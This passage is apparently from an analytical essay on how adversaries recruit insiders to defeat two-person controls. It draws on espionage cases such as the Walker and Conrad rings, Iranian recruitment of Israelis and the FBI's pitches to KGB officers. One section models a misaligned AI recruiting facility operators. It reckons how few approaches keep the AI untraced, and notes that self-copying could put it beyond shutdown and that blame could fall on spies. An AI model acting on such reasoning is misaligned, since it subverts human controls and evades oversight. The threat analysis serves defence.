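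But an executive usually learns that a criminal has approached an employee because the employee reported it. Approaches that staff kept to themselves would rarely appear in the survey, so a reporting rate near 100 percent was almost guaranteed. SC Media found industry experts sceptical even of an earlier round, in which 48 percent of executives described such approaches. *Insider Threat Indicators and Detection*, by the consultancy Kroll, then repeated the 65 percent figure as if every approach had happened while the survey was being conducted, between 7 December 2021 and 4 January 2022.

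In the survey, about half of the executives who knew of an approach said their company had suffered a ransomware attack, compared with about one in six of the others. Criminals who have chosen a company may approach its staff and attack its computers separately, so this difference doesn't show that employees had agreed to help.

Colleagues who notice something odd are probably a weaker safeguard than the person approached. In Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Navy sailor gets 30-year sentence for espionage attempt with 'Russian agents'*, FBI agent James Dougherty says people often suspect a friend or colleague but do nothing because they don't want to "rock the boat". The 10 and 30 percent reporting rates in the model of a two-person control therefore remain guesses.

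### A report in Nevada and silence in Israel

In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, travelled to the United States to recruit an employee at Tesla's battery plant in Nevada. He and his partners wanted the employee to put malicious software into the company's network so that they could steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Fortune (2020), Kriuchkov explained the plan to the employee on 3 August, after dinner and drinks in Reno. He later offered the employee $1 million.

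The employee told Tesla, which promptly told the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Electrek (2020) reports that the employee had not refused the offer and went on meeting Kriuchkov while wearing a hidden microphone. The FBI also learned about the group's earlier attacks through these meetings. Agents arrested Kriuchkov before he could leave the country. He pleaded guilty in March 2021 and faced no more than ten months in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021).

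The Tesla case is encouraging because the employee told his employer about the approach even though he had a good deal to gain, was under nothing like the reporting duty of cleared employees, and had no security officer reminding him every year. But according to Fortune, the explicit request prompted his report. The case also shows that the worst possibility in the model is realistic, since Kriuchkov spent more than two weeks planning with someone who had already reported him.

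Kriuchkov's group apparently thought a personal visit was worth the risk of arrest. A year later, according to Kroll, criminals instead emailed the staff of another company and offered 40 percent of a $2.5 million ransom, which also comes to $1 million. The group's choice to send someone in person fits Mulligan's argument that people trust a meeting more than a message.

An Israeli case from late 2026 went differently. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* describes an indictment that the defendants have yet to answer in court. Prosecutors allege that an acquaintance in Ukraine offered a student paid work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity, and that the student brought in a soldier, who recruited two more men. When their Telegram contact asked for photographs of an airport, one of the men allegedly told two others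 that this was clearly Iranian espionage, and one of those two replied that they should demand more money.

The soldier also asked a woman he knew to film the coast at Eilat. She recognised the place as a military base and refused. The newspaper mentions no report by her or anybody else, though the police would have good reason to keep an informant out of an indictment. If nobody did report, understanding what a request means is not enough to make people speak up. To report, members of the group who had taken money would have had to confess to their earlier tasks, but as far as we know the woman did not have that reason to stay silent.

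Their silence didn't protect the operation for long. The contact took place in October and November, and the authorities made the arrests in November. An adversary can't assume he is safe just because everyone he has approached keeps quiet.

### Recruiting strangers in bulk

Large online campaigns are the closest thing to a public test of cheap, deniable recruitment. The Five Eyes security agencies described one in a bulletin on 3 June 2026. According to the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, Chinese military intelligence officers pose as consultancies or recruitment firms and advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts. Applicants write a trial report on an innocuous subject, and the recruiters then tell those who do well that the client wants less public material. They pay between a few hundred and several thousand dollars a report.

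The campaign involves thousands of adverts. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that officers increasingly let people come to them, where they used to make contact themselves. This removes much of the officers' early risk, because few people report a job they applied for, and those who find the advert suspicious may just ignore it. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* adds that recruiters may conceal whom they work for so that the recruit can plausibly deny knowing. Kuo's story about a consultancy in Taiwan gave Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, the same deniability.

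The agencies say they have identified people who did this work, and that some were prosecuted or lost their jobs or clearances. They give no figures for how many people applied, reported the adverts or handed over secrets. Many applicants have no direct access to classified information, and part of the concern is that China can combine their unclassified reports into something more sensitive. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation a fabrication.

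An advert attracts whoever happens to want the work, so it is much less useful to an adversary who needs two particular operators.

The numbers are better for Iran's recruitment of Israelis. Israel Hayom (2024) reported that the authorities had investigated 37 Israelis that year and indicted 27, while dozens had stayed in contact with Iranian handlers and Iran had targeted hundreds more. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that 25 people were indicted and 120 incidents thwarted in 2025. By July 2026 prosecutors had filed indictments in more than 60 cases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment*.

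These counts are hard to reconcile. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, says that Iranian plots to use Israelis rose by 400 percent in 2025, yet slightly fewer people faced charges than the year before. Charges may lag behind arrests, or the agency may count plots that never produced a recruit. Few of the allegations have been tested in court either. Lior Shalev (2026), writing for the Israeli site mako, found in October that the great majority of the cases were still undecided after two years of arrests.

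Nobody has published the share of Israelis who report an approach, but there is a hint about the share who accept. In May 2026 thousands of Israelis received text messages that openly offered money for intelligence work. Shalom Ben-Hanan, a former Shin Bet official, said that his wife gets such a message every other day, and that Iran may be satisfied with one or two recruits out of thousands. Suppose two people in 5,000 accepted. If the controllers of a chokepoint accepted at the same rate and decided independently, two named controllers would both accept about once in six million attempts. A mass text message is a crude pitch, so a careful adversary should do much better.

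Most early recruits had little to offer. New Lines Magazine reports none of the detainees it describes had access to classified information, and nearly all earned a few hundred dollars at most. One man's task was to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it. Many apparently thought they had found an ordinary job. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) lists others who were accused of burning vehicles and taking part in assassination plots. One of them, a 72-year-old man, told his interrogators he didn't know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars.

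Some later recruits did have real access. Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026) describes charges against two air force technicians who allegedly kept in contact with an Iranian agent for about a year. Prosecutors have also charged a reservist with passing on the locations of Iron Dome air defence batteries, and a soldier received five years in prison for sending footage of missile interceptions. Cheap online contact can evidently reach insiders, and some will keep quiet about it for a long time. But these cases involve passing on information, and Iran could use whichever soldiers answered.

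Russia has recruited through Telegram too, often for sabotage. In March 2024 several men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held goods for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had dealt on Telegram with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years. Ukraine has arrested hundreds of people, many of them teenagers, over similar attacks. We don't know how many others ignored or reported the offers. Most of these recruits did a single violent job in a place anybody could reach, so we can learn little from their cases about whether a stranger online could recruit a vetted operator.

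### What a report costs a sender nobody can arrest

A state loses very little if somebody reports a false profile and the networking site deletes it. The loss is larger if the report leads investigators to the sender's other conversations, as one report led the FBI to the earlier attacks by Kriuchkov's group. Investigators can also identify the people behind the profiles. In November 2025, MI5 sent Parliament an alert that named two women as alleged fronts for Chinese intelligence, according to UNB. Both would presumably struggle to approach a British politician again under those names, though their employer can find replacements.

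Reports also let a government warn everyone else. The Five Eyes bulletin does this for people with clearances. In Israel, security officials asked a prominent rabbi to record a video urging people not to cooperate with Iran, and others have made similar appeals in Yiddish to the ultra-Orthodox community. At least nine of the cases come from that community, and officials have still struggled to contain the problem.

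The recruits suffer most. Israel has opened a special wing for them at Damon Prison, while their handlers remain in Iran. Arrests should make the next recruit more nervous and perhaps more expensive, but an intelligence service that needs only a few photographs can look for someone who hasn't heard about the arrests.

Iran kept recruiting after prosecutors had brought more than 60 cases. This is probably the best evidence for the view that deniable contact removes the old limit on approaches, because Iran evidently thinks the campaign is worthwhile despite repeated exposure. An embassy officer could not have kept working after a fraction of those failures. But Iran can tolerate them because its recruits are nearly interchangeable, which is not true of the people at a two-person control.

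### Hiding the sender and hiding the attempt

Iran's text messages concealed neither their sender nor the attempt to recruit, and the campaign could still produce recruits.

At a guarded chokepoint, hiding the attempt matters more to the sender than hiding their identity, because a security manager who learns of the attempt can protect the control without knowing whether a government or a criminal gang is behind it.

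The manager has to recognise what he has been told, which gives a deniable approach an advantage. DCSA considered only about one report in ten serious, and an operator who mentions a friendly stranger from a job site adds one more vague report to tens of thousands. Bulk campaigns probably make this worse. People who receive an Iranian offer every other day will surely stop reporting them, and a security office that receives hundreds of identical reports may miss the one that is different.

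An organisation can reduce this problem by handling reports from controllers separately. At a facility with 250 employees that files 2.5 reports a year, the average for DCSA's contractors, two controllers who report as often as everyone else would together file about one report every 50 years. Foreign services may well be more interested in controllers than in other staff, so the real rate could be several times higher. Even then, the security office could thoroughly investigate every report from controllers, including those that look like spam.

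### When a real offer looks like a fraud or a sting

A recruiter who hides his identity well also hides it from the person he wants to recruit. An operator who receives an offer from an unknown account can't easily tell whether it comes from a foreign intelligence service, a swindler who will never pay, or investigators running a sting to see whether he will accept.

Even a small suspicion that an offer is a sting could be enough to deter an operator. Suppose he has no scruples, would be safe working for a real recruiter, and thinks prison would be ten times as bad as the money would be good. He should refuse if he thinks the chance of a sting is more than 1 in 11. If he also thinks half of the other offers are frauds, the threshold falls to 1 in 21.

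An insider who receives an approach would have good reason to worry that it is a trap. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's database who began spying after 1989, investigators stopped about a quarter before they passed anything. In May 2025 the FBI arrested an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency who, it alleges, had arranged to give secrets to an undercover agent posing as a foreign official. He worked in the agency's insider threat division, according to SOFX's *U.S. Military IT Specialist Arrested for Attempted Espionage* (2025), so he might have been expected to know about stings. Private employers set traps too. One financial firm told Hitachi ID that it sends "false requests in critical areas" when it hears of disgruntled employees or poor performance reviews.

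Robert Hoffman's case shows that the risk of a sting doesn't stop everyone. Hoffman worked on submarines during 20 years in the US Navy and was regularly trained to report suspicious contacts without delay. The FBI became concerned in 2011, when he told friends he was going to Belarus to see women he knew would not be there. He also did not tell security officers about the trip. In September 2012, after he had retired, an undercover agent posing as a Russian operative knocked on his door with a message. She gave him a week to reply by email, and he replied within hours.

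Hoffman asked for payment or help finding a job. He also worried about security and preferred to pass material physically rather than electronically. He then left encrypted drives containing secret and top secret information in a hollow tree three times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Sailor Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison for Attempted Espionage*. He seems either not to have considered that he might be dealing with the FBI or not to have been concerned enough to stop.

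The case is weak evidence about how many people would agree. The FBI chose Hoffman because he had already behaved suspiciously, so he was not a typical member of the Navy. The approach was not purely remote either, since a woman came to his house. He had also retired, so he could sell what he knew but could not operate anything.

After the third drop, Hoffman went to the FBI's office in Norfolk and handed over a diary and other evidence, according to Fox News' *Jury convicts former sailor of attempted espionage* (2015). His lawyers told a judge that the FBI had entrapped him although he had tried to confess, UPI (2012) reported, but the jury convicted him. He may have gone to the FBI because he had second thoughts, or because he guessed that somebody was watching him and wanted an excuse.

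If the agents had really been Russian, his visit would have come too late to protect the secrets. It might have come in time to protect a chokepoint, because if an adversary recruits one operator in September and needs until the spring to recruit the other, a confession in between would ruin the plan. A quick acceptance is therefore less valuable to that adversary than to a service that only wants documents.

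Uncertainty about identity can also cost the sender money. Israeli prosecutors accuse a 24-year-old computer science student of posing as an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They say that he used AI tools to forge military documents and that he and his brother sold false information to an Iranian handler for about 100,000 shekels. Their lawyer argues that the information was false and did Israel no harm. AI tools can help people pose as useful recruits as well as help adversaries pose as recruiters. An adversary might not discover that he had recruited the wrong person, or someone who didn't exist, until he needed the control open.

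Stings could supply the missing reporting rate, because the organisation that stages them knows how many people it approached. About 80 staged approaches to randomly chosen staff would be enough to measure a reporting rate of 30 percent to within ten percentage points. Testing only disgruntled staff, as the financial firm does, would not give a representative figure. Frequent tests might also teach staff to treat a real approach as another exercise, which would be harmful if they deleted it instead of reporting it out of habit.

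### An officer, a state online and a misaligned AI

How much a report costs depends on who sent the message and on whether anyone finds out.

| | Officer abroad | State working online | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports the contact | Arrest or expulsion | Loss of a false account | Loss of a false account |
| Investigators identify the sender | Damage to sources and diplomatic relations | Public blame, perhaps sanctions | Loss of access, retraining or shutdown |
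| The facility learns of the attempt | Probable loss of the chokepoint | Probable loss of the chokepoint | Probable loss of the chokepoint |

A state that approaches people online avoids most of the risks an officer took in Moscow or Paris. It can also survive being identified. China denied the Five Eyes allegations, and Iran advertised its involvement. A misaligned AI might not survive, because whoever discovered what it was doing could ask the company that runs it to switch it off. Such an AI would therefore have a much stronger reason than Iran to care about each report.

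Suppose each person an AI approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting the contact, and each report has a 5 percent chance of leading investigators to the AI. After 1,000 approaches, investigators would almost certainly have found it. The chance would be 18 percent after 40 approaches and 1 percent after two. Mass recruitment in the Iranian style would therefore be reckless, but the risk of being identified would hardly be a reason for the AI not to approach two operators. Its main difficulty, like anyone else's, would be that either operator could refuse or warn the facility.

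The 5 percent figure could be wrong in either direction. A company that keeps records of everything its model writes could match them against messages an operator had saved, and might identify the AI after a single report. If the AI had copied itself to computers outside the company's control, investigators might never trace it, and it might be impossible to shut down even if they did. It would then be in much the same position as a state working online.

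Investigators may also blame the wrong party. An operator who receives a suspicious offer will naturally suspect criminals or foreign spies, which would benefit an AI that had made the offer. This mistake will become less likely as more incidents become public. The Mythos 5 incident prompted the UK AI Security Institute to build a test for such behaviour, and a misaligned AI that cared about its successors would also have to consider that a report could lead to more tests like it. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within weeks, and cared only about its own plans, might decide that it had little to lose by asking.

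## How several insiders in one organisation have been recruited

Foreign intelligence services have recruited several insiders in one organisation many times, but seldom by approaching each of them from outside. In the best-documented cases, someone already working for the service brought in his own friends and relatives. While hunting a mole, the FBI instead approached Russian intelligence officers one after another until one agreed to help. In wartime, armies have openly called on large numbers of enemy commanders to stop fighting.

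### The Walker ring

John Walker, the Navy radioman whom the FBI arrested in 1985, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he had already passed the Navy's psychological screening for people with access to nuclear weapons when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967. The KGB feared a trap, as the CIA later did with Tolkachev. But Walker had brought a list of code settings that the KGB could compare with papers from another spy, and the KGB's station chief recruited him after a two-hour talk.

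The KGB warned Walker never to tell his family. Within a year his wife Barbara found a bag of classified documents. He admitted what he was doing and took her along when he left a package for his handlers.

Walker's first recruit was Jerry Whitworth, another radioman. According to Blum's *Spy Ring* (1986), they met in 1970, when Walker was Whitworth's boss at a training centre in San Diego. They sailed together at weekends, and once Walker had the idea of recruiting Whitworth, he began "probing" him, as he put it. In September 1974 he made Whitworth swear an oath of secrecy before explaining anything. Walker testified that he suggested the buyer was an ally such as Israel, or perhaps the Mafia, and offered $2,000 to $4,000 a month. Whitworth's one concern was whether Barbara knew. He eventually received $332,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage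 Is Upheld*.

At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, Walker's KGB contact denounced him for recruiting another source. Walker agreed to bring in nobody else, but then asked three members of his family to join him.

| Whom Walker asked | Relationship | Year | Answer | First told investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Whitworth | Friend | 1974 | Agreed | 1984, in anonymous letters |
| Laura Walker Snyder | Daughter, in the Army | 1979 | Refused | 1985, when the FBI interviewed her |
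| Arthur Walker | Brother, at a defence contractor | 1981 | Agreed | 1985, after John's arrest |
| Michael Walker | Son, on an aircraft carrier | 1983 | Agreed | 1985, when investigators questioned him |

Whitworth came close to ending the ring. From May 1984 he wrote to the FBI under the name RUS, hinting at what he had done. Agents replied through newspaper advertisements and offered to meet him in Mexico. In August he decided not to go ahead, writing that his past was very unlikely to come out "as long as I remain silent", and the FBI could not trace him.

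That same month Barbara, by then divorced, demanded $10,000 from Walker and threatened to tell everything. He talked her out of it by reminding her of their children. In November, after Laura urged her to speak, she called the FBI, about 16 years after learning his secret. She did not know that Michael was spying too. FBI Studies (2015) reports that she later said she would have taken the secret to the grave if she had known about Michael.

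The agent who interviewed Barbara saw that she had been drinking, suspected she was acting out of ill feeling, and recommended no follow-up. A month later, a supervisor making a routine check of inactive files noticed the report and sent it to the office in Norfolk, where Walker lived. According to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022), Barbara had meanwhile told Walker and Arthur about her call, but Walker didn't believe her. He was still delivering documents when the FBI arrested him in May 1985, six months after the call.

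The Walker ring can be used as a rough check on the model's invented figure of a 1 percent chance of confession per recruit per month. Barbara and the three recruits kept the secret for a combined total of about 380 months, and two of them wrote to or called the FBI in that time, which is a rate of about half a percent per person per month. But the ring is famous because it lasted so long, and rings that end sooner must have a higher rate.

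Walker also collected information on strangers through a detective agency he ran. His business partner told Blum that she had compiled at least ten background reports on naval officers, covering matters such as affairs and gambling, for what Walker called a corporate client. Investigators suspected that he was looking for people to blackmail, and in 1986 they were still searching for a possible fifth member of his ring. But everyone they had identified was a relative or a close friend. The reports contained the kind of information a data-driven recruiter would want, but as far as anyone knows, Walker recruited no one with them.

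### The Conrad ring

The ring named after Clyde Conrad, the Army sergeant who kept his clearance while selling secrets, grew in much the same way. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, Sandia National Laboratories, 2019) traces it through four generations of recruits. In 1971 Hungarian military intelligence recruited Zoltan Szabo, a Hungarian-born US Army sergeant, by offering him money and better treatment for his parents in Hungary. By 1975 Szabo had recruited Conrad, who looked after the classified documents in an infantry division's war plans section in West Germany. Conrad recruited a younger sergeant, Roderick Ramsay, who brought in others without telling Conrad.

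Conrad first asked Ramsay for small favours, such as taking photographs and carrying cash across a border, and only later for secret papers. Douglas London also tested Bilal in small steps, but Conrad could do it at work, where nobody would wonder why two sergeants were talking. Conrad also didn't look like a risk. Quinn (2013) writes in *Clyde Conrad arrested for espionage, August 23, 1988* that colleagues knew him as "Mr. Plans" and that supervisors had used their influence to keep him in the job.

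Conrad also invited at least four Army colleagues to join an illegal moneymaking scheme, and none of them reported him. One told investigators he "just figured that Old Clyde had something going", like almost everyone else in the Army at the time. The four may not have realised that the scheme was espionage, but they knew that a man with custody of war plans was proposing a crime. A rule requiring staff to report only suspected spying would probably not have helped.

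German authorities arrested Conrad in August 1988, 13 years after he began spying. By most accounts, the first warning of a leak came from a Western source inside the Soviet bloc, not from anyone in the division.

Ten Americans took part in the two rings, and a foreign intelligence officer recruited only one of them, Szabo. Walker volunteered, and as far as these accounts show, the other eight joined through a member.

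### Korbein Schultz and his friend

A recruiter can use the same route online. In 2022 a man claiming to work for a geopolitical consulting firm contacted Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, through a freelance work website. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), describes what followed almost day by day. Schultz received $200 for a first paper on what the war in Ukraine meant for Taiwan. Within weeks the man was asking for non-public documents and paying more for them.

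On 27 September the man said another option was to find a "third partner". The next day Schultz replied that he had a few prospects and a friend interested in writing reports. By 7 October Schultz had passed on a file from that friend, a fellow soldier. Schultz and the man gave the friend a codename and discussed how to protect him.

The friend was an intelligence analyst at the command responsible for the region that includes China, the Justice Department said when a court sentenced Schultz to 84 months in prison. Schultz and his contact wanted someone with better access to classified material, and agreed to recruit the friend in a "nice and slow fashion". In November the friend supplied a paper on lessons learned, which the contact dismissed as too simple. Schultz kept working until authorities arrested him in March 2024, by which time he had sent at least 92 sensitive documents for about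 $42,000.

The friend may never have become a spy. The indictment does not charge him, and it leaves open whether he knew where his work was going and whether he reported Schultz. He may have thought he was earning a little money from an ordinary consultancy. But ten days after raising the idea, someone abroad had obtained work from him, a second analyst, without having to approach him.

It should worry a security manager that Schultz was eight months into the conspiracy when, in February 2023, he signed a memorandum acknowledging that he had to report any suspicious request for secrets within 24 hours. It should also worry them that the contact found him through a job site, because his listed duties included looking after his battalion's keys. The indictment describes no request to misuse the keys.

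### Why a friend can skip the assessment

A friend often already knows what an outside recruiter would spend months finding out. He also has an innocent reason for every conversation, so the target has no foreign contact to report and colleagues see no stranger.

Friendship or family ties also make the target less likely to report a pitch, an advantage no amount of personal data could give an outsider. An employee loses nothing by reporting a stranger, but Laura Walker would have sent her father to prison by reporting him. She and the four colleagues Conrad sounded out said nothing to the authorities until investigators came to them, though Laura eventually persuaded her mother to speak.

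Walker is known to have asked four people, and three said yes. If two friends each had that 75 percent chance of accepting and decided independently, both would accept 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for two well-assessed strangers in the model. Friends and relatives also account for about a third of the recruited spies in Herbig's database.

But these rings make asking a friend look safer than it is. A prompt report would have ended either ring before it became famous, so we should expect long-lived rings to involve people who kept quiet. If a sailor had made the same pitch to a friend in 1974 and the friend had gone straight to the security office, histories of espionage would hardly mention the case.

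An outsider who relies on his first recruit to recruit others also loses control over who hears the secret. The KGB could not stop Walker from asking his daughter to spy, and Conrad didn't know whom Ramsay was asking. Each member who approaches someone puts the whole group at risk, and he may misjudge that risk because he needs the money or wants company.

### The trail between members

Once investigators have one member's name, they can easily find the people close to him. Barbara Walker identified Arthur and a man she called Jerry "Wentworth" in her report to the FBI. In John Walker's house, agents found reports on the ring's activities in which he had replaced each member's name with a letter. Michael became a suspect before the arrest because he was John's son and still in the Navy.

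According to the Washington Times (2017), on the day of Conrad's arrest the FBI told an agent in Florida to find Ramsay and ask him about Conrad, because the two had served together. ClearanceJobs' *Failed Polygraph Exposed U.S. Army and NATO War Plans Exchanged for Pot* (2022) reports that Ramsay later identified Jeffrey Gregory, one of his recruits. Gregory then failed a polygraph and confessed to filling a flight bag with 20 pounds of classified documents.

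An outsider who makes every approach himself has one real advantage: he can recruit two strangers separately and keep them ignorant of each other, so neither can betray the other. How much this helps depends on how long the secret has to last. The KGB cared about the trail because it wanted Walker's documents year after year. An adversary who needs a control open only once may not care that investigators could identify both operators afterwards, provided nobody talks beforehand.

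### About forty pitches to find one mole

The clearest public example of an outsider approaching many members of one service is the FBI's attempt to recruit KGB officers. In 1985 the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko told the Americans that his service would pay $1 million for each CIA officer it recruited. Michael Rochford, one of the FBI agents who worked with him, thought the FBI should do the same to the KGB. He told *Washingtonian* ("The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind", 2018) that he travelled the world and pitched "anywhere between 38 and 40 KGB officers", because "the more people we asked, the more chance you have to get it".

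By the 1990s he was looking for a mole in American intelligence, who proved to be the FBI agent Robert Hanssen. Guinness World Records' *Highest sum paid for a single piece of intelligence* says that Rochford's group made cold pitches to current and former Russian officers for most of the decade, offering $1 million and resettlement in the United States, and that nobody accepted. (Guinness is not an authority on espionage, and it gets the first name of another spy in the story wrong.)

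The man who finally agreed, Aleksandr Shcherbakov, had left Russian intelligence in 1995 with a copy of the mole's file, which he hid in his mother's garage. By 2000 he was divorced, out of work and in debt to criminals. After months of bargaining, the FBI paid him $7 million, and he handed over the file that November. The FBI arrested Hanssen three months later.

Shcherbakov had prepared for this sale years before anyone made him an offer, so Rochford did not have to change a loyal officer's mind. The FBI had to find him, and many approaches or good data can help with that kind of search. The case is a poor guide to whether an adversary could win over somebody who has no such plan.

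One acceptance in about 40 approaches is a rate of 2.5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate for targets like these could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 13 percent. There may also have been other successes, because Washingtonian calls the man who accepted "one of" Rochford's sources. If the rate is 2.5 percent and targets decide independently, an adversary who can use anybody has a 64 percent chance of at least one acceptance from 40 approaches. If he needs two particular people, the chance that both accept is 1 in 1,600.

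Neither account gives the number of officers who reported Rochford. At the 30 percent rate that the model uses for unassessed targets, Moscow would have learned of a dozen of his pitches. It could then have warned the mole to lie low, but it could not have protected a copy of the file that it didn't know existed, and a loyal officer in one country could not have stopped Rochford from approaching one in another country. A dozen such reports from a single facility would lead its managers to change the locks.

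### Open appeals to commanders in war

Before and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces dropped tens of millions of leaflets on Iraqi troops and contacted some officers directly by email and telephone. They urged commanders not to fight and explained how to surrender. American officials later said they had also paid some senior officers to stay out of the war. Planners hoped whole units would change sides or surrender intact. Very few did, but a great many soldiers went home. We can't easily separate the effect of the messages from that of the bombing.

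From 2020 the Taliban made local deals with Afghan government forces, often through village elders, offering safe passage and sometimes money to men who gave up their weapons and posts. The deals began in rural districts and spread to provincial capitals as the Americans withdrew. The first capital fell on 6 August 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

Israel tried threats in June 2025. Israeli operatives telephoned more than 20 senior Iranians in the first hours of Israel's attack on Iran, according to press reports based on officials' accounts and a recording. In the recorded call, the operative told a general that he had 12 hours to flee with his family or die, and asked him for a video renouncing the government. No commander is publicly known to have changed sides as a result. Iran replaced the commanders Israel had killed and kept firing missiles until the ceasefire. The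 calls may still have frightened and distracted people, which was probably much of their purpose.

None of these senders had to worry about being reported, because everybody knew who they were and what they wanted. A report could even help them. If an Afghan officer told his superiors that the Taliban had offered him terms, they would also learn that the officer in the next district had probably received the same offer.

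Each commander's expectations of what the others would do mattered more than secrecy. If his neighbours are going to surrender, holding out will probably get him killed for nothing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can change what a whole group does. Suppose that one of ten commanders will surrender whatever the others do, a second will surrender once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for all nine. All ten then surrender, one after another. But if the second waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first surrenders. Two armies with almost the same morale can therefore respond very differently to the same appeal.

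### What carries over to a chokepoint

An open appeal would be nearly useless to an adversary who needs a guarded control opened in secret, because the appeal itself would warn the facility. The pressure to follow others also works differently on an operator than on a commander. A commander who holds out alone may die for a lost cause, but an operator who refuses keeps the control shut even if all of his colleagues have agreed.

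This would change if the adversary were visibly about to take power. Operators might then expect resistance to fail everywhere and give in openly, as Afghan garrisons did. But by then the adversary would be winning by force or fear and would have little need to recruit anyone quietly.

Rochford's method applies a little better, at least to an adversary who can choose among many facilities or who needs a single insider for information such as the names on the roster.

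A ring that grows from within is the most serious threat, because it is the only one of these methods that has repeatedly produced several secret insiders. It is also a partial answer to Mulligan's argument that people will come to distrust whatever reaches them through a screen. A state or a misaligned AI working online would need to earn only one operator's trust, and that operator could then talk to his partner face to face. This is how Schultz's contact got as far as he did.

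The first recruit still has to bring in the person who holds the other key, whereas Walker and Conrad could ask whoever they thought would agree. Suppose an operator knows three of his 39 colleagues well enough to ask. If the facility pairs people at random, his partner on a given shift will be one of those three about one time in 13. Fixed pairs make the risk much higher, because two people who work night shifts together for years may well become friends. The rule meant to make them watch each other can then give the first recruit a friend to bring in, as Walker brought in Whitworth. Rotating the duty makes such friendships less likely, though the first recruit could still exploit a grievance he shares with a colleague.

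### Has anyone recruited both halves of a two-person control?

Neither ring shows an outsider doing this. Each member could copy documents without anyone else's consent, so a new recruit only gave the buyer more material. The security researcher Laura Heath wrote her thesis on one of the Navy systems that Walker betrayed. In the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, she asks why the system was so defenceless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone". In a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2005), a man who said he had served in the Navy at the time recalled that two-person control of code materials came in after Walker's arrest. His memory is weak evidence of the earlier rules, but if he was right, the Navy adopted two-person control because of Walker, and Walker never had to defeat it.

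The robbers at Brink's-Mat and the Northern Bank defeated two-person controls, but they did so by coercing the keyholders. Pedersen adds that the corrupt employee at Brink's-Mat had supplied a front-door key and details of the alarm, and then pretended to be a victim.

A closer case is the 1855 theft of gold from safes on a train between London and Folkestone. Each safe needed two keys. The two men who planned the theft, one of them a former railway employee, recruited a guard and a clerk who still worked for the company. The clerk helped them copy one key. They copied the other after taking it from a cupboard in an office that the staff had left unattended. Although they recruited two insiders in one organisation, they never had to persuade a second keyholder.

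There seems to be no well-documented public case in which an outsider separately recruited both people in a two-person control and used them to get past it. Ordinary fraud may include some examples, since banks often require two signatures and many staff thefts get little attention.

The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that it can't be done. Governments keep some cases secret, and no record would show a pair of recruits whom an adversary is holding in reserve, or an attempt in which the first operator refused and told nobody. But a successful attempt is harder to hide than espionage, because somebody will usually notice an empty vault, whereas Walker could copy a list of codes and leave the original in the safe.
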